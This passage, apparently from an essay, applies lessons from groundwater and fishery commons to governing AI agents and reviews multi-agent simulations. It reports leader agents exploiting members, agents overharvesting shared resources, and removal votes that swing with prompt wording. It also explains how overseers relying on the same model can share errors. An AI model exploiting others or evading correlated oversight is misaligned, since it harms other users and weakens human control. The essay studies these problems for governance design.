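This is more than the gain of 1 in a group of 11 but less than it in a group of 12, so thirty agents would need at least three groups to keep every leader honest.

This is a good argument for several centers, and it doesn't require agents to have local knowledge or trust one another. But the calculation assumes that the leader can't replace a member who leaves. If an owner can replace an agent that leaves by starting another copy, the threat of leaving no longer works.

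Agents' errors may also not be independent. Farmers on one canal misjudge the weather in different ways, so some of their mistakes cancel out. If a hundred agents run on the same model and it underestimates the load on a server, they may all send too many requests at once. Ruan and Zhang warn that a shared model can also make their checks fail, because the agents that verify the same work may all make the same mistake. They recommend using models from several companies.

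For most of these conditions, the nearest equivalent of the pumper is the agent's owner. Owners are identifiable and have money and long-term interests, and a court can order them to pay. The evidence from shared resources therefore applies better to companies that agree on limits for their agents than to agents that make rules on their own.

### Conditions for the authorities

Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby's enabling conditions concern the authorities in a polycentric system more than its users. For each condition, the table compares resource cases that met it with the position of authorities over AI agents, mostly organizations in a federated setting.

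| Enabling condition | A resource case that met it | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities use different kinds of rules | Los Angeles basins limited pumping in different ways, and Orange County set no limit | Likely where organizations write their own rules, less so if they copy one supplier's |
| Authorities exist at several levels | In Peru, a national platform sent alerts and communities decided how to respond | Organizations can join a federation, but the levels above it are still forming |
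| Their powers match the extent of the problem | One district covers both West and Central Basins | Each organization controls only its own agents, so the federation has to cover the rest |
| They have ways to deliberate and learn together | Landholders and several levels of government adjusted their plans for Tuppal Creek | Possible, but sending messages between agents is not enough |
| They are accountable | Households in one Nepali forest supervised the guards they paid | Possible where agents have known owners |
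| General rules apply to all of them | State law bound every Los Angeles basin | Law binds owners, and a federation can add its own rules |
| They have ways to resolve conflicts | Courts settled disputes between basins | Courts can hear owners, but agents act much faster |

A federation of known companies could meet most of these conditions if its members built the institutions. Accountability and general rules would be much harder to achieve in an open network. This supports a narrow version of premise 7, because meeting the conditions only makes a polycentric system more likely to work well and doesn't show that it would do better than a single authority.

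### What the experiments found

Much of this research builds on GovSim, a simulation of a shared resource that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. The agents share a pool of up to 100 units, and each privately decides how many to take. What remains then doubles, up to 100 units, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. GovSim also lets the agents talk between rounds. According to Ruan and Zhang, even the best models tested in 2024 avoided collapse less than 54 percent of the time.

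Rehm, who works at Meta, let five agents write laws for a fishery of this kind. Each law was a short computer program that took effect if a majority voted for it. Each agent needed seven fish a round, or 35 for the group, for up to twelve rounds. The lake could supply 50 a round in the easy version, but this fell to 28 in the hardest. Rehm ran each of eight models, from four companies, five times under each set of conditions.

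In the easy version, groups survived without anyone starving in 21 of 40 runs without laws (52.5 percent) and 30 of 40 runs with them (75 percent). The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. In the hardest version, the rates were 0 and 2.5 percent, so making laws hardly helped when fish were scarce.

Two changes helped much more in the hardest version. Survival rose to 27.5 percent when the agents reasoned longer, and to the same level when they instead started with a reserve of 100 units. With longer reasoning, all 11 successful groups had expelled members. Rehm counts them as successes because nobody starved, much as a recovering water table can look like success after the poorest households have left. With the reserve, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. As in Los Angeles, an outside supply made self-government much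 easier.

Rehm also let one agent pass laws without a vote. Survival was 15 percent, compared with 2.5 percent under majority voting, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment compares one ruler with one assembly, so it tests community management and not polycentric governance, which would need several authorities.

The votes depended heavily on wording. When Rehm had agents vote on a law that would remove one of them, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Another law passed 8 percent of the time when the ballot named an agent for immediate removal, and 55 percent of the time when the removal came later. People also respond to wording, but a farmer's stake in her land doesn't depend on how a question is worded. A regime that agents support under one prompt may lose their support after an update.

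Results also vary between models. In Rehm's easy version, laws improved survival for five of the eight models and reduced it for one. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that when resources were plentiful, smaller models often survived longer if the prompt made them selfish, while altruistic groups sometimes took too little and starved.

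Willis and colleagues studied groups of up to 256 agents. They had three models write strategies for resource sharing and other dilemmas, with instructions to favor either the group or the individual. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instruction earned the most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low.

The arithmetic of their resource game suggests one reason. An agent that doesn't hold back doubles its harvest. With four agents, one such agent lowers the next round's stock by about 16 percent, but with 64 agents it lowers the stock by less than 1 percent, so it loses almost nothing by overharvesting. The agents couldn't talk, identify one another or make rules, so the result, like Hardin's pasture, is a warning about agents without governance and isn't evidence against governing them.

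Mukhopadhyay and colleagues came closest to studying polycentric governance. Their 30 agents could work alone, join a leader or become one. In ten simulations, several centers formed repeatedly, but no arrangement was stable. Agents gathered in large groups to save money, leaders exploited them, members left, and new groups formed. The researchers also gave the same decisions to GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, a smaller and a larger model. Both were about equally willing to lead, but Sol exploited members more often. Experiments with small models may therefore underestimate how hard the most capable agents would be to govern.

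The simulations show that several centers can emerge among agents, and that a dominant group can break up when agents leave. They don't show that the agents end up better off than under one authority, and the centers don't manage a resource that can run out. A test of premise 7 would give a polycentric and a centralized regime the same resource, models and shock, and repeat the comparison with different prompts.

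### Sharing capacity and preventing severe harm

The evidence from shared resources is relevant to rules for sharing computing capacity or access to a server. In both settings, each user's overuse harms the others, and people can see the effect and change the rules. Companies whose agents share an interface could reasonably start with what worked for groundwater pumpers, such as public records of use, limits set by the users themselves, and light penalties for a first offense. They could also expect coordination to take less effort than it did for pumpers, although the number of pairs that must deal with one another still grows quickly with the size of the group.

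Other limits exist to stop agents from doing severe or irreversible harm, such as disabling a hospital's computers or helping someone build a weapon. Research on shared resources provides little evidence about these limits. The victims may have no say in the rules, and a single breach can be enough to cause the harm, whereas groundwater pumpers usually learned from damage that built up over years. In West Basin, one of the closer cases, seawater spoiled part of the aquifer while its users were still negotiating, which isn't encouraging.

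The best argument for central control of these limits is that the weakest authority determines the risk for everyone. Suppose 20 authorities each set their own safety limits, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a failure that harms everybody. The chance of at least one failure is about 18 percent a year and 87 percent over ten years. A single authority with twice the yearly risk, 2 percent, would have about an 18 percent chance of failing over ten years. Variety is useful when a bad rule ruins one canal and the neighbors learn from it, but much less so when the neighbors suffer the same disaster.

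The best argument for several independent overseers is that a single authority can be wrong, slow or captured, with nobody able to correct it. The Murray-Darling limits, which the royal commission said ignored climate projections, are an example. Suppose three overseers must all approve a risky use of agents, and each wrongly approves 10 percent of the dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, all three will approve only 0.1 percent. If half of each overseer's errors come from a flaw they share, such as reliance on the same AI model, the figure is about 5 percent. Overseers therefore need different sources of information as well as separate offices. Requiring all three to approve also blocks more harmless uses. If each wrongly rejects 10 percent of those, and their errors are independent, together they will reject 27 percent. That may be acceptable for preventing a catastrophe, but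 it is a lot for sharing a server.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because twenty authorities are dangerous if any one of them can permit a harmful act, while three overseers add safety if each can refuse it. Setting one binding limit for everyone and requiring several independent bodies to all approve any exception would address both concerns. But any one overseer should be able to stop an agent that is already causing harm, because waiting for all of them to agree could take too long.
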